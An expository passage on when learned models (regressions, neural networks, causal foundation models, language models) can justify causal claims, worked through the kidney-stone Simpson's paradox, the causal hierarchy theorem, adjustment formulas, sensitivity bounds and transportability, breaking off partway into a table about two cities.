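# When learned models support causal claims about the world

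## Predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action

Causal inference is the part of statistics and computer science that studies the effects of actions, such as prescribing a drug or switching off a gene. A predictive model instead uses the known facts of a case to estimate an unknown one, such as whether a patient will recover. It can do this well without getting the effect of any action right. For example, patients who take a drug may recover less often than those who don't, only because doctors give it to the sickest patients. A model that has learned this pattern will predict recovery well, but it would be a mistake to use it to decide whether to prescribe the drug.

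People now ask many kinds of learned model about the effects of actions, including regressions on hospital records, neural networks trained on cell measurements, and large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. What would justify believing their answers? This question is older than any of these systems, and a set of surgical records from the 1980s illustrates most of what makes it difficult.

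### The kidney-stone records

*Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments for kidney stones, including two kinds of surgery. In the study's records, 350 patients had open surgery, in which the surgeon exposes the kidney, and another 350 had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small puncture. The researchers counted a treatment as a success if, after three months, the stones were gone or had shrunk to less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 cases (78%) and keyhole surgery in 289 (83%).

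On those totals keyhole surgery looks like the better choice. The 1986 paper also has tables by stone size, from which Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, take this breakdown:

| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

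Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall. The rows add up correctly. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) introduces the paradox with these same counts. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (Loukas and Chung, 2023) gives another example from 1910, when the overall death rate from tuberculosis was higher in Richmond than in New York, but the rates among Black residents and among white residents were both lower in Richmond.

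The way doctors chose treatments explains the kidney stone results. Large stones are harder to clear by either method. As Bottou and colleagues point out, doctors knew how large each patient's stones were and preferred the less invasive treatment for milder cases. Three quarters of the open operations were for large stones (263 of 350), against fewer than a quarter of the keyhole operations (80 of 350). So the 78% success rate for open surgery comes mostly from hard cases, and the 83% rate for keyhole surgery mostly from easy ones. Stone size here is a confounder, a common cause of the action and the outcome that makes them correlate even if the action has no effect. Steven Julious and Mark Mullee pointed out the reversal in the *British Medical Journal* in 1994 and called Simpson's paradox an "extreme example" of confounding. Charig (1995) quotes the phrase in a reply, *Confounding and Simpson's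 paradox*.

### Adjusting for stone size

A fair comparison would try both treatments on the same mix of patients. Of the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones. Suppose that all 700 had gone to open surgery, and that it had worked as often for each size of stone as it did in the records. The overall success rate would then be the average of the two rates, weighted by the share of each size among all patients:

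Open surgery: 0.931 × 0.51 + 0.730 × 0.49 = 0.833

Keyhole surgery: 0.867 × 0.51 + 0.688 × 0.49 = 0.779

Open surgery's deficit of 4.6 percentage points has become an advantage of 5.4. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) does the same calculation with more heavily rounded inputs and gets 83.2% against 78.2%. The 5.4 points estimate the average treatment effect, which is the mean outcome if everyone had one treatment minus the mean outcome if everyone had the other.

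The estimate is right only if stone size is the only confounder, which is an assumption about how the hospitals worked that the table cannot confirm. *Confounding* (2018), a web essay on the example by Léon Bottou, suggests another possible confounder, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could easily have influenced the choice of operation and would certainly have influenced the result. If the best surgeons did most of the open operations, some of the 5.4 points are due to their skill rather than the method. The date of the operation could also be a confounder, since the operations took place between 1972 and 1985 and hospital care may have improved over those years.

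Open surgery's lead in the small-stone row also depends on 43 operations on the ureter, the duct that drains the kidney. Loukas and Chung list the 1986 counts by type of open operation but leave these out because the data lack some values of stone size for them. Subtracting the listed counts from the usual table shows that all 43 are in the small-stone row and all were successes. Without them, open surgery cleared 38 of 44 small stones (about 86%) and keyhole surgery 234 of 270 (about 87%). The adjusted rates become 79% for open surgery and 77% for keyhole surgery, so open surgery still leads, but by much less and only because of the large stones. Whether the 43 cases belong in the comparison depends on whether those patients could have had the keyhole operation instead, which is a medical question.

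The 5.4-point advantage could also be due to chance, since only 80 patients with large stones had keyhole surgery and the standard error is roughly 3.4 points. Records of more patients from the same hospitals would shrink that error but would not remove the bias from a missing confounder.

### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes the raw rate from the adjusted rate. P(y | x) is the chance of outcome y among cases where an observer finds x. P(y | do(x)) is the chance of y if someone intervened to set x. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a barometer. Rain is likely when the reading is low, but pushing the needle down by hand does not change the weather. In the kidney-stone records, P(success | open surgery) is 0.78. If stone size is the only confounder, P(success | do(open surgery)) is 0.83.

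Writing s for stone size, and Σₛ for a sum over its values, the two quantities are

P(y | x) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) × P(s | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σₛ P(y | x, s) × P(s)

Both lines average the same success rates for each stone size, but with different weights. The upper line uses the proportions of stone sizes among patients who got treatment x, which for open surgery are 25% small and 75% large. The lower line, called the adjustment formula, uses the proportions among all patients. It gives the effect of the action if s includes every confounder and the treatment does not change s. It also requires some patients on each treatment at every value of s, because otherwise the sum would be missing a success rate.

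A causal graph shows such assumptions as a diagram, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the kidney stone graph, arrows run from size to treatment, from size to outcome, and from treatment to outcome. Two routes therefore connect treatment and outcome. One is the direct arrow, which represents the treatment's effect, and the other, which Pearl calls a back-door path, runs backwards from treatment to size and then forwards to outcome. Comparing patients with stones of the same size blocks the back-door path and leaves the effect.

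A structural causal model (SCM) has more detail. It is a set of equations for how each variable arises from its direct causes and from chance:

Size = f₁(U₁)

Treatment = f₂(Size, U₂)

Outcome = f₃(Treatment, Size, U₃)

The U terms stand for everything outside the model, such as a surgeon's habits or a patient's general health. Assuming that size is the only confounder means assuming that these terms are independent. If skilled surgeons favoured open operations and also got better results, skill would be part of both U₂ and U₃, so the two terms would not be independent.

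To work out the result of an action in an SCM, one replaces the equation for the variable with the chosen value, so that the middle line becomes Treatment = open surgery. The other equations stay the same. Bottou makes this assumption explicit in *Confounding*. The outcome is a function of the patient's condition and the procedure, and that function must not change when doctors change how they choose procedures. Without some such assumption, records made under one policy could not be used to predict outcomes under another.

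Splitting the data by every recorded variable can give the wrong answer. Suppose the rows marked "small" and "large" had given the size of the fragments left behind a week after the operation. Fragment size is partly a result of the treatment, so comparing only patients with similar fragments would hide part of the treatment's effect. If there were no confounders, the totals of 78% and 83% would be the right figures to compare. Every number in the table could be the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know which variable affects which to choose between the totals and the rows.

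### Randomization

An experimenter can avoid much of this by assigning the treatment with a coin flip. In the SCM, the coin flip replaces the equation for treatment. In the graph, the arrow from size to treatment disappears, along with any arrow to treatment from a cause that nobody has thought of. No back-door path remains, so within such a trial P(y | x) equals P(y | do(x)), and comparing the two groups estimates the effect. Data from cases in which someone set a variable from outside are interventional. The kidney-stone records are observational because nobody assigned the operations for the purpose of study.

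Randomization balances the groups in a trial on average, but not in every draw. Loukas and Chung re-examine the 1948 trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, known as the first modern randomized trial. Of the 55 patients on streptomycin, 30 began in poor condition, compared with 24 of the 52 controls. Even so, 38 patients on streptomycin improved, compared with 17 controls, and balancing the groups by sex and starting condition makes the estimated benefit larger. Such imbalances arise by chance, and larger trials reduce them.

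Many experiments are impossible or unethical to run. Zhang and colleagues give the example of making people smoke to see whether they get cancer. Others are just slow and expensive. Bottou and colleagues, who worked on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine Bing, report that testing a single change there typically took a couple of months.

Julious and Mullee concluded from the kidney stone data that "randomised trials are therefore necessary to demonstrate any treatment effect". Román (2026), in *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation*, disagrees. He invents a dataset with the same reversal, adjusts it by reweighting as above, and obtains the result that a trial would be expected to give, 13 recoveries in 15 against 12 in 15, without running one. His calculation is sound, but he stipulates the causal graph along with the numbers. We can't simply assume that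 surgeons' experience made no difference for the actual patients of 1986, so Julious and Mullee have the stronger argument on this example.

Even a good trial can't answer some causal questions. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (Gendron, Witbrock and Dobbie, 2023) follows Pearl in sorting questions into three levels. Questions of association concern what one can infer from seeing, such as whether patients who had open surgery recover less often. Questions of intervention concern the effect of doing something, such as how many patients would recover if all of them had open surgery. Counterfactual questions concern cases that have already gone one way, such as whether a particular patient whose keyhole operation failed would have recovered after open surgery. A trial answers the question about intervention but generally doesn't settle the counterfactual one, because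 no patient goes through both histories.

### What ordinary training learns

Most machine learning works at the level of association. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the pooled training data. Under the usual measures of error for probabilities, a model scores best when its output equals P(y | x) in the population the data came from. A model trained this way on the treatment each kidney-stone patient received will learn success rates of 78% for open surgery and 83% for keyhole surgery, which are correct as predictions of the outcome given the treatment.

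Developers then test the model on records held back from training. If these come from the same hospitals, a low error shows that the model has learned P(y | x) well, but it is no evidence about P(y | do(x)). Suppose a second group of hospitals chose every operation by coin toss and had true success rates of 78% and 83%. The model would have exactly the same error there as in London. Its figures would be the effects of the operations in the second group, but in London, if the adjustment is right, the operation with the higher figure is the less effective one.

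Accuracy may not even depend on whether a model takes the treatment into account. Success was the more common result in all four combinations of treatment and stone size, so the most accurate yes-or-no forecast is "success" for every patient. That forecast is correct for 562 of the 700 patients, or 80%. A model that ignores the treatment can therefore match the best accuracy possible on these records, even if the other model uses stone size.

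If stone size is added to the inputs, the model learns different probabilities, P(y | x, s). If size is the only confounder, those estimates also hold when someone intervenes to set a patient's treatment. A predictive model can therefore give correct causal answers, but trusting them depends on the assumption that there are no other confounders, which the error score does not test.

Bottou and colleagues describe a case from Bing in which a better predictor would probably have made the system worse. The search engine ranked ads partly by a model's estimate of the chance that a user would click on them. The team considered a new model that would also use the top ad's estimate to predict clicks on the second ad. In three hours of traffic, users clicked on the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the top ad had a high estimate and 6.2% of pages where it had a low one, probably because people who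 search in order to buy something click more on every ad. The relation reversed once the team split the pages by the second ad's own estimate. Where that estimate was low, users clicked on the second ad on 4.8% of pages with a high estimate for the top ad and 5.1% of pages with a low one. Where it was high, the rates were 15.6% and 18.1%.

A model that used this pattern would probably predict clicks more accurately. It would also lower the scores of second ads on commercial searches, so more of those ads would drop to the sidebar, where users are less likely to notice them. Bottou and colleagues expected this to lose clicks and money "despite the higher quality of the click probability model". They inferred this from logged data and added that confounders unknown to them might reverse the conclusion again.

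Gendron and colleagues state that supervised and unsupervised learning can answer only questions of association, and that the causal hierarchy theorem makes the gap between the levels exact. This position applies less clearly to language models. They too train by prediction and are passive learners, systems that learn from records without acting. But the texts they train on include reports of experiments other people did, such as randomized trials and gene knockouts, as well as reports of what people merely observed.

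Researchers disagree about what would justify relying on any of these models to predict the effect of an action. The strictest view is that a causal claim requires causal assumptions or experiments, and that no amount of passively collected data can replace them. Others hold that stability can substitute for experiments, because a relation that stays the same across many hospitals, countries or periods is probably causal. Some think that models learn causal knowledge from text and from the tasks they train on, since people have already done much of the experimenting and written down the results. Still others would trust a model's forecast of the next experiment if it had correctly forecast the results of many earlier ones, regardless of how the model works internally.

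## The view that causal claims need causal assumptions or experiments

The motto of this view, "no causes in, no causes out", comes from the philosopher Nancy Cartwright. In *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, she argues that science can measure capacities, the powers of things to make other things happen, and that probabilities are one instrument for doing so. But probabilities measure capacities only under the right conditions. For example, a difference in recovery rates measures a drug's power to heal only if there are no confounders. That condition is itself a causal claim, so an analyst must already have some causal knowledge to get more from the statistics.

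Judea Pearl writes in *The Book of Why* that deep-learning systems with only observational data and no causal model "will never be able to answer questions about interventions" (quoted in Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021, *The Causal-Neural Connection*). In *Causal Inference*, which compares three frameworks for the subject, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) also start from the position that studying interventions takes assumptions beyond those needed to study associations.

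### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved a formal version of the motto. The theorem concerns a fixed list of observable variables, each with finitely many values, and the true structural causal model (SCM) behind them, M\*. This model determines the facts at each of Pearl's three levels, which the paper calls layer 1 (association), layer 2 (intervention) and layer 3 (counterfactuals). Layer 2 "collapses" to layer 1 for M\* if every SCM over the same variables that matches M\* on all of layer 1 also matches it on all of layer 2. Observations alone would then determine the effect of every action. Collapse is defined the same way for the other pairs of layers.

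According to the theorem, almost all SCMs have no layer that collapses to a lower one. Bareinboim and colleagues group together SCMs that agree on all three layers and represent each group as a point whose coordinates are between 0 and 1. The set of points where any collapse occurs has Lebesgue measure zero, which means it takes up no volume in the space, just as a line drawn on a square has no area. An SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of having a collapse.

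The theorem allows exceptions, even though they have zero probability. In one of the paper's examples, a coin sets X, and Y copies X. Experiments on that system settle every counterfactual question about it. One might object that nature does not draw its mechanisms at random, and that simple deterministic laws could be these exceptions.

This objection has some force for counterfactuals but none for the effects of actions, because all the exceptions concern the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues show that layer 2 never collapses to layer 1, meaning that for any SCM there is another with the same observational probabilities but different effects. If the variables depend on one another at all, a single hidden cause that sets all of them can produce the same probabilities without any of them affecting the others. If they are all independent, one can add an effect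 that doesn't change the observational probabilities.

### Two models with the same records

The smallest example uses one unobserved fair coin, U. In model A, U sets both X and Y. In model B, U sets X, and X sets Y.

Model A: X = U, Y = U

Model B: X = U, Y = X

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1, Y=1) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(X=0, Y=0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P(Y=1 given X=1) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) | 1/2 | 1 |

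Suppose X is taking a drug and Y is recovering. In both models, everyone who takes the drug recovers and nobody else does. If we give everyone the drug, setting X = 1, half the patients recover in model A, where the coin still determines Y, and all of them recover in model B, where X determines Y.

More data will not help distinguish the models. Any possible set of n records has the same probability under both, (1/2)ⁿ, so no number of records favors either one. A larger network doesn't help either, since a small one can already learn the observed pattern perfectly and will have zero error on held-out records whichever model is true. Knowing that patients took the drug before they recovered doesn't help, because that can be true in both models. But a trial would quickly distinguish them. If ten people take the drug because an experimenter told them to, all ten will recover in model B, while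 the chance of that in model A is 1 in 1,024.

Records can also show no sign of a real effect. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, patients have two hidden traits, each present in half of them independently of the other. Those with the first trait recover anyway. The drug would cure those with just the second trait, but the patients who take it are those with both traits or neither. The records show a 50% recovery rate with and without the drug, as they would if the drug were useless. Giving it to everyone would raise the rate to 75%.

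No test on the records can check the assumption that X and Y have no hidden common cause, because it is true in model B and false in model A, and both models produce the same records. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a related result in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. Any assumption that would generally let one infer counterfactuals from experiments cannot be verified statistically, even by someone who knows the order in time of all the variables.

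In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) produced the same problem in trained networks. They made images of three handwritten digits in which ink colour tracked digit size, and trained classifiers on 60,000 of them. The classifiers made no errors on held-out images, but when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers' outputs differed from the shape-based labels for 26% of the edits. Colour-based labels differ from the shape-based labels equally often, which suggests that the networks had learned to use colour.

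The same paper shows that any learner restricted to observations has a worst-case error of at least half the largest disagreement between two models that both fit the records, because any answer close to one model is far from the other. Interventions can remove this error. The paper's procedure repeatedly picks an edit on which the remaining candidate models disagree, observes the result and discards the candidates it contradicts. It needed 13.6 edits per image on average to guarantee agreement on all other edits up to a set size. But the guarantee assumes the true model was among the candidates. In one set of cases where it was not, twenty further random edits refuted 69% of the guarantees. So even someone who can run experiments needs assumptions to extend the results to experiments not yet run.

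### Neural causal models

A large enough neural network can approximate any function. Xia and colleagues examined whether such a network, trained on enough data, will also learn the true mechanisms. They built SCMs out of neural networks, called neural causal models. Each variable has its own network, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two variables can share a random input, which represents a hidden common cause.

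They proved that for every SCM there is a neural causal model that matches it on all three layers, so these networks can represent the truth. They also proved that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies to these networks. A neural causal model that fits the observational data perfectly may give the wrong answer about an intervention, because other neural causal models fit equally well and give different answers. Training for fit will find one of these models, but the training objective does not distinguish the true one from the others. With the coin data, a network for Y that takes X as its input and a network for Y that takes only the hidden coin will both fit perfectly, but the first implies an effect of model B's size and the second implies no effect.

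Their remedy is to impose a causal graph before training. The graph determines which variables each network may take as inputs and which networks may share random numbers. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, it rules out model A, and every neural causal model that fits the data gives P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1. If the graph also allows a hidden common cause, both models remain and the effect is undetermined. In principle, one can check whether the effect is determined by finding the largest and smallest effects among all the networks that respect the graph and fit the data. If they are equal, the data and the graph together determine the effect. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that, for any graph, decides whether the effect is determined and estimates it if so.

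This view separates identification from estimation, which ordinary machine learning does not need to do. Identification means showing that the data and the stated assumptions fix a single answer. Estimation means computing that answer from a finite sample. In the kidney-stone records, identifying the 5.4-point advantage of open surgery as a causal effect requires assuming that stone size is the only confounder. The standard error of 3.4 points describes the uncertainty in estimation. Neural networks can be very good at estimation, but they cannot fix a failure of identification that way.

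*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) rejects the idea that more data, memory and computation would eventually solve every decision problem. The theorem supports this position for a system that has only observations of the variables in question.

### What the theorem leaves open

Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. It compares each SCM with *all* others over the same variables, and an analyst who can rule some of those out may be able to answer a causal question.

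A known graph is the most familiar way to do this. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of rules for turning expressions with "do" into ordinary probabilities. It is complete, so if a graph makes an effect identifiable, the rules will yield a formula for it. The analyst does not always have to measure the confounder. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms the rest. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have. Of those who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if everyone took it, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. Nobody has recorded resistance, but doctors prescribe by blood pressure alone, so comparing patients with the same blood pressure blocks the back-door path, and the adjustment formula gives exactly 25%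 and 40%.

Sometimes a graph helps even though a hidden confounder affects both action and outcome directly. Suppose that some unrecorded trait makes people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but that smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the trait has no other influence on tar. Writing x for smoking, m for tar and y for cancer, the front-door formula is

P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) × Σₓ′ P(y | x′, m) × P(x′)

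The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar, which nothing confounds. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. Few real problems fit these conditions, and analysts use the method much less often than back-door adjustment.

An instrument is a variable that affects the treatment, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and influences the outcome only through the treatment. For example, a clinic might send reminder letters to patients chosen by lottery. Suppose the letters raise the share of patients who take a drug by 20 percentage points and the share who recover by 4. If the drug works equally well for everyone, taking it raises a patient's chance of recovery by 4/20, or 20 percentage points. Without an assumption like equal benefit, an instrument generally gives only a range of possible effects.

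Restricting the form of the equations can allow even more to be learned from observations. Ibeling and Icard note that if every equation is linear, the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped) and there are no hidden common causes, then every model can be learned from observations alone. This works because a regression run in the true causal direction leaves errors that are independent of the cause, while one run backwards does not. With Gaussian noise, both directions look the same. However, the analyst now has to believe that the equations are linear and that there are no hidden common causes.

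Someone who makes none of these assumptions can still compute bounds. Of the 700 kidney-stone patients, 350 had open surgery, and it succeeded for 273. If all 700 had had open surgery, it might have failed for all of the other 350 or succeeded for all of them, so its success rate would be between 273/700 (39%) and 623/700 (89%). The same reasoning gives 41% to 91% for keyhole surgery. The advantage of open surgery is therefore between −52 and +48 points. For a yes-or-no outcome and two treatments, such a range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so nobody can tell from it which treatment is better. In the coin example, the bounds on P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) are 1/2 and 1, and models A and B give those two values.

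The theorem also doesn't cover a learner whose data include experiments. Experiments done elsewhere can supply the missing causal information, though applying their results to a new population requires further assumptions. Some researchers reply that the texts used to train language models already contain causal facts.

### Causal foundation models

*Causal Foundation Models* (Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell, 2026) reviews a new kind of network that seems at first to avoid the need for causal assumptions or experiments. The user supplies a table of observational records, names the treatment and the outcome, and gets an estimated effect in seconds, without drawing a causal graph or training anything. These systems are prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers (the architecture behind language models) trained on a huge number of simulated datasets to answer questions about a new one.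 The new dataset is given as context, like a prompt, and the network's weights do not change.

Developers train a causal foundation model by repeating four steps:

1. Draw an SCM at random from a "prior", a program that generates imaginary causal worlds.
2. Run the SCM to produce a table of observational records.
3. Intervene on the same SCM to get the true effect of the treatment.
4. Show the network only the observational table, ask for the effect, and adjust its weights according to its error.

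For a case with recorded traits x, the loss in the simplest version of one such model, CausalFM, is

−log q(y(1) − y(0) | x, D)

Here D is the observational table, y(1) and y(0) are the simulated outcomes with and without treatment, and q is the probability density the network gives to their difference. Training has to use simulations because no real dataset contains both outcomes for the same person. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, trained CausalFM this way in about 24 hours on one graphics processor. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the first three have between 2.7 million and 20 million parameters.

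The causal assumptions enter at step 1. In CausalFM's basic version, the simulator gives the treatment and the outcome separate noise, so none of its worlds contains a hidden common cause of the two. A network trained on those worlds in effect learns to adjust for the recorded variables. Given the kidney-stone table, it should return a figure close to the 5.4 points. It would return the same figure even if the best surgeons had done most of the open operations, because the table would be the same.

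The coin example shows how much depends on this step. Suppose three developers train the same architecture, one on worlds like model A, one on worlds like model B and one on an equal mixture. Each then gives their network the same billion records. For P(Y=1 | do(X=1)), the first network outputs 1/2 and the second outputs 1. The records are equally probable under both models, so the third network still gives the models equal weight and outputs 3/4, which is wrong in both worlds.

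Ma and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a prior gives some probability to worlds that produce the same records as the true one but have a different effect, and these differences do not happen to average out, the network's estimate will not reliably converge to the true effect, however many records the user supplies. They use this result to criticize Do-PFN (Robertson and colleagues, 2025), whose simulated worlds include some with hidden confounders and some without. The paper on a third model, CausalPFN, had shown that the model's estimates converge to the truth if and only if the worlds in its prior make the quantity identifiable, so its prior includes only worlds without hidden confounding. CausalFM has separate networks for the back-door, front-door and instrument settings, and the user has to choose the right one.

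Do-PFN's broader prior is meant to make the network report more uncertainty when hidden confounding might be present, a possibility that a network like CausalPFN cannot represent. This is a sensible aim, but Do-PFN predicts the distribution of outcomes under an intervention, and for a yes-or-no outcome that distribution is given by a single probability. A prediction of 3/4 could mean that the network is certain the drug gives a 75% chance of recovery, or that it considers 50% and 100% equally likely.

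Newer models let users supply some of their causal knowledge. Stith and colleagues describe one by Reuter and colleagues (2026) that accepts partial information about which variables cause which others, and another, TabPFN-CFM, that accepts a full causal graph. Both estimate effects better with this information. Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Data-informed Adaptation of Foundation Models for Causal Effect Estimation*, complain that it is hard to know which assumptions most causal foundation models rely on for a given dataset. Their method chooses among several estimation strategies by checking whether cases that a strategy treats as similar also have similar outcomes. This can help with estimation, but it still assumes there are no hidden confounders.

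### How well they estimate effects

Stith and colleagues tested the first three models on data derived from Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme. The benchmark keeps the real participants' characteristics and simulates their outcomes, so the true effect is known. It uses two comparison groups of non-participants, CPS and PSID, named after the surveys they come from. The error below is the distance between the estimated and true average effect, as a fraction of the true effect.

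| Method | Error, CPS | Error, PSID | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.17 | 0.24 | 18 s |
| Do-PFN | 0.88 | 0.89 | 115 s |
| CausalFM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 31 s |
| T-learner | 0.28 | 0.04 | 1,803 s |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.15 | 0.08 | not given |

The last two rows are conventional methods. A T-learner fits one outcome model to the treated cases and another to the untreated, then takes the difference between their predictions. Inverse propensity weighting gives more weight to cases that received a treatment unusual for people like them. CausalPFN did about as well as these methods on the CPS data and worse on the PSID data. The T-learner took about a hundred times as long as CausalPFN, mostly because of tuning. Do-PFN and CausalFM consistently shrank the effect towards zero and missed most of it. If the programme had raised earnings by $1,000, an error of 0.94 would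 therefore mean an estimate of about $60.

CausalFM failed even though it makes the same identifying assumption as CausalPFN, and that assumption is true in this benchmark. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, CausalFM had the lowest error of nine methods in estimating individual effects on another semi-simulated dataset derived from the same LaLonde study (0.478, against 0.482 for Do-PFN and 0.652 for the best conventional method). The researchers simulated the outcomes differently in the two tests. A correct identifying assumption evidently does not guarantee a good estimate, and a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence of how a method will perform on another dataset.

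Others have found related problems. According to Stith and colleagues, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026) found biases in some of these models, tentatively traced them to priors with too little confounding, and proposed a correction. Mourao and colleagues (2026) found signs that CausalPFN's intervals contain the true effect less often than they should, though it is unclear whether they applied the model's calibration step. Ham and colleagues (2026) studied the errors that arise when a user includes a variable that the treatment has affected, which is the same mistake as adjusting for the size of stone fragments after surgery.

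Strong predictive networks do not automatically do better as components of conventional methods either. Weckstein (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, used general-purpose prior-data fitted networks to supply the two predictions that a "doubly robust" estimator needs, each case's outcome and its probability of treatment. The networks matched conventional regressions on simple simulated data, but they also showed signs of memorizing which cases had been treated, which spoils the estimated probability of treatment.

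The results in the table don't test this view's central claim. The simulated outcomes depend only on recorded characteristics, so the benchmark has no hidden confounding. It measures how well a network estimates causal effects when identification is guaranteed. Real records come with no such guarantee, and a network's score on this benchmark gives no reason to think its estimate would still be accurate if a confounder were unrecorded.

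### Sensitivity to hidden confounding

Ma and colleagues advise users who doubt the identifying assumptions to carry out a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. A rough version can be done by hand for the kidney stone example. Suppose experienced surgeons succeed 18 percentage points more often than others with either operation and either size of stone, and that for each size they did 80% of the open operations but only 50% of the keyhole ones. Their skill would then account for 0.18 × 0.30 = 5.4 points, the whole apparent advantage of open surgery. People who know how those hospitals assigned their surgeons would have to judge whether a gap that large is plausible.

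Javurek, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks*, trained a network to do this kind of analysis in general. The user supplies the records and a number, Γ, that limits the strength of hidden confounding. Γ caps the difference between the distribution of the hidden variable among patients who got a certain treatment and its distribution among all patients with the same recorded traits. In a randomized trial, the two distributions would be the same. The network returns lower and upper bounds on the average outcome under a treatment, which the user can use to calculate bounds on the effect. The lower and upper bounds are equal when Γ allows no hidden confounding, and they move apart as Γ rises.

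Training such a network is harder than training CausalFM, because simulating a world gives its true effect but not the bounds, which depend on all the other worlds that would produce the same records. For each simulated dataset, the researchers search for changes to the hidden variable's distribution that push the result as high or as low as possible, with a penalty for exceeding the allowed confounding. They vary the penalty to get bounds for a range of Γ, then train the network to predict those bounds. The finished network is orders of magnitude faster than methods that repeat the search for every new question, so an analyst can try many values of Γ instead of running one check at the end.

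Javurek and colleagues considered having the network output a probability distribution over the effect and taking a range from it. They rejected this because records can at most determine the bounds. How probability is spread between the bounds depends entirely on which worlds the developers chose to simulate, as with the answer of 3/4 in the coin example. IV-ICL, another 2026 model, described by Stith and colleagues, takes its bounds from such a distribution for problems with an instrument and hidden confounders. It gave more reliable bounds than conventional methods in its makers' tests, but the same objection applies, since a different set of simulated worlds could give a different range from the same records.

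Bounds of this kind are probably the most defensible result a network can produce from observational records alone. If open surgery still appeared better at every value of Γ that surgeons considered realistic, the hospitals would have good grounds to prefer it without a trial. But the records cannot establish which values are realistic, because a larger Γ is always compatible with the same data.

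## Carrying a causal finding to a new population

A randomized trial measures a treatment's effect on the people who took part, but the people who use the result are usually interested in other patients. For example, agencies that decide which drugs a health system will pay for typically apply trial results to populations unlike the trial's, as *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem* (2026) points out. The same problem arises when someone trains a model in one place and uses it in another.

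In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give a theory of when a causal effect found by experiment in one population can be computed for another where researchers can only observe. They call this transportability. They object that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Earlier writers had mostly listed these threats, the things that can go wrong when applying a study elsewhere, without stating the conditions under which its findings would carry over.

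### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram is a causal graph that two populations share, plus extra nodes, usually drawn as squares. Each extra node has an arrow to a variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. A variable's mechanism is the equation that produces it from its direct causes, together with the distribution of the chance influences on it.

Suppose a hospital today wants to use the kidney-stone results from the 1980s. If its patients have a different mix of stone sizes, a selection node points to size. If its surgeons choose operations by different rules, another node points to treatment. If its keyhole instruments are better, a third points to outcome.

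The mix of stone sizes hardly matters here. Open surgery's advantage was 6.4 points for small stones and 4.3 for large ones, so if size is the only confounder, the advantage for any mix lies between those figures. The rules for choosing operations don't affect the result. Pearl and Bareinboim show that an analyst can ignore a node that points only to treatment, because an intervention overrides those rules. But better instruments would make the old success rates for keyhole surgery useless, and reweighting by stone size wouldn't correct them.

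Predictions can be harder to carry over than effects. An unrecorded trait may influence both which operation surgeons choose and the outcome. If surgeons in another population choose differently, the success rate among patients who had open surgery will then change even though the operation works as before. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives a simple case in which the outcome's causal function is the same in both populations but the prediction still can't be transferred.

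Leaving out a node is a substantive assumption. Omitting the one that points to outcome assumes that a patient with the same stone and the same operation has the same chance of success in both hospitals. Mehrotra, Glymour and colleagues (2019), in *Variable selection for transportability*, note that excluding a node is a stronger assumption than including it. But a cautious analyst can't add nodes everywhere, because with a node on every variable, the populations share no mechanism and the trial provides no information about the new population.

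### Three differences between two cities

Pearl and Bareinboim's main examples concern a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. The paper gives no numbers, so suppose these are the results:

| Group | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 70% | 40% | +30 points |
| Old | 40% | 30% | +10 points |

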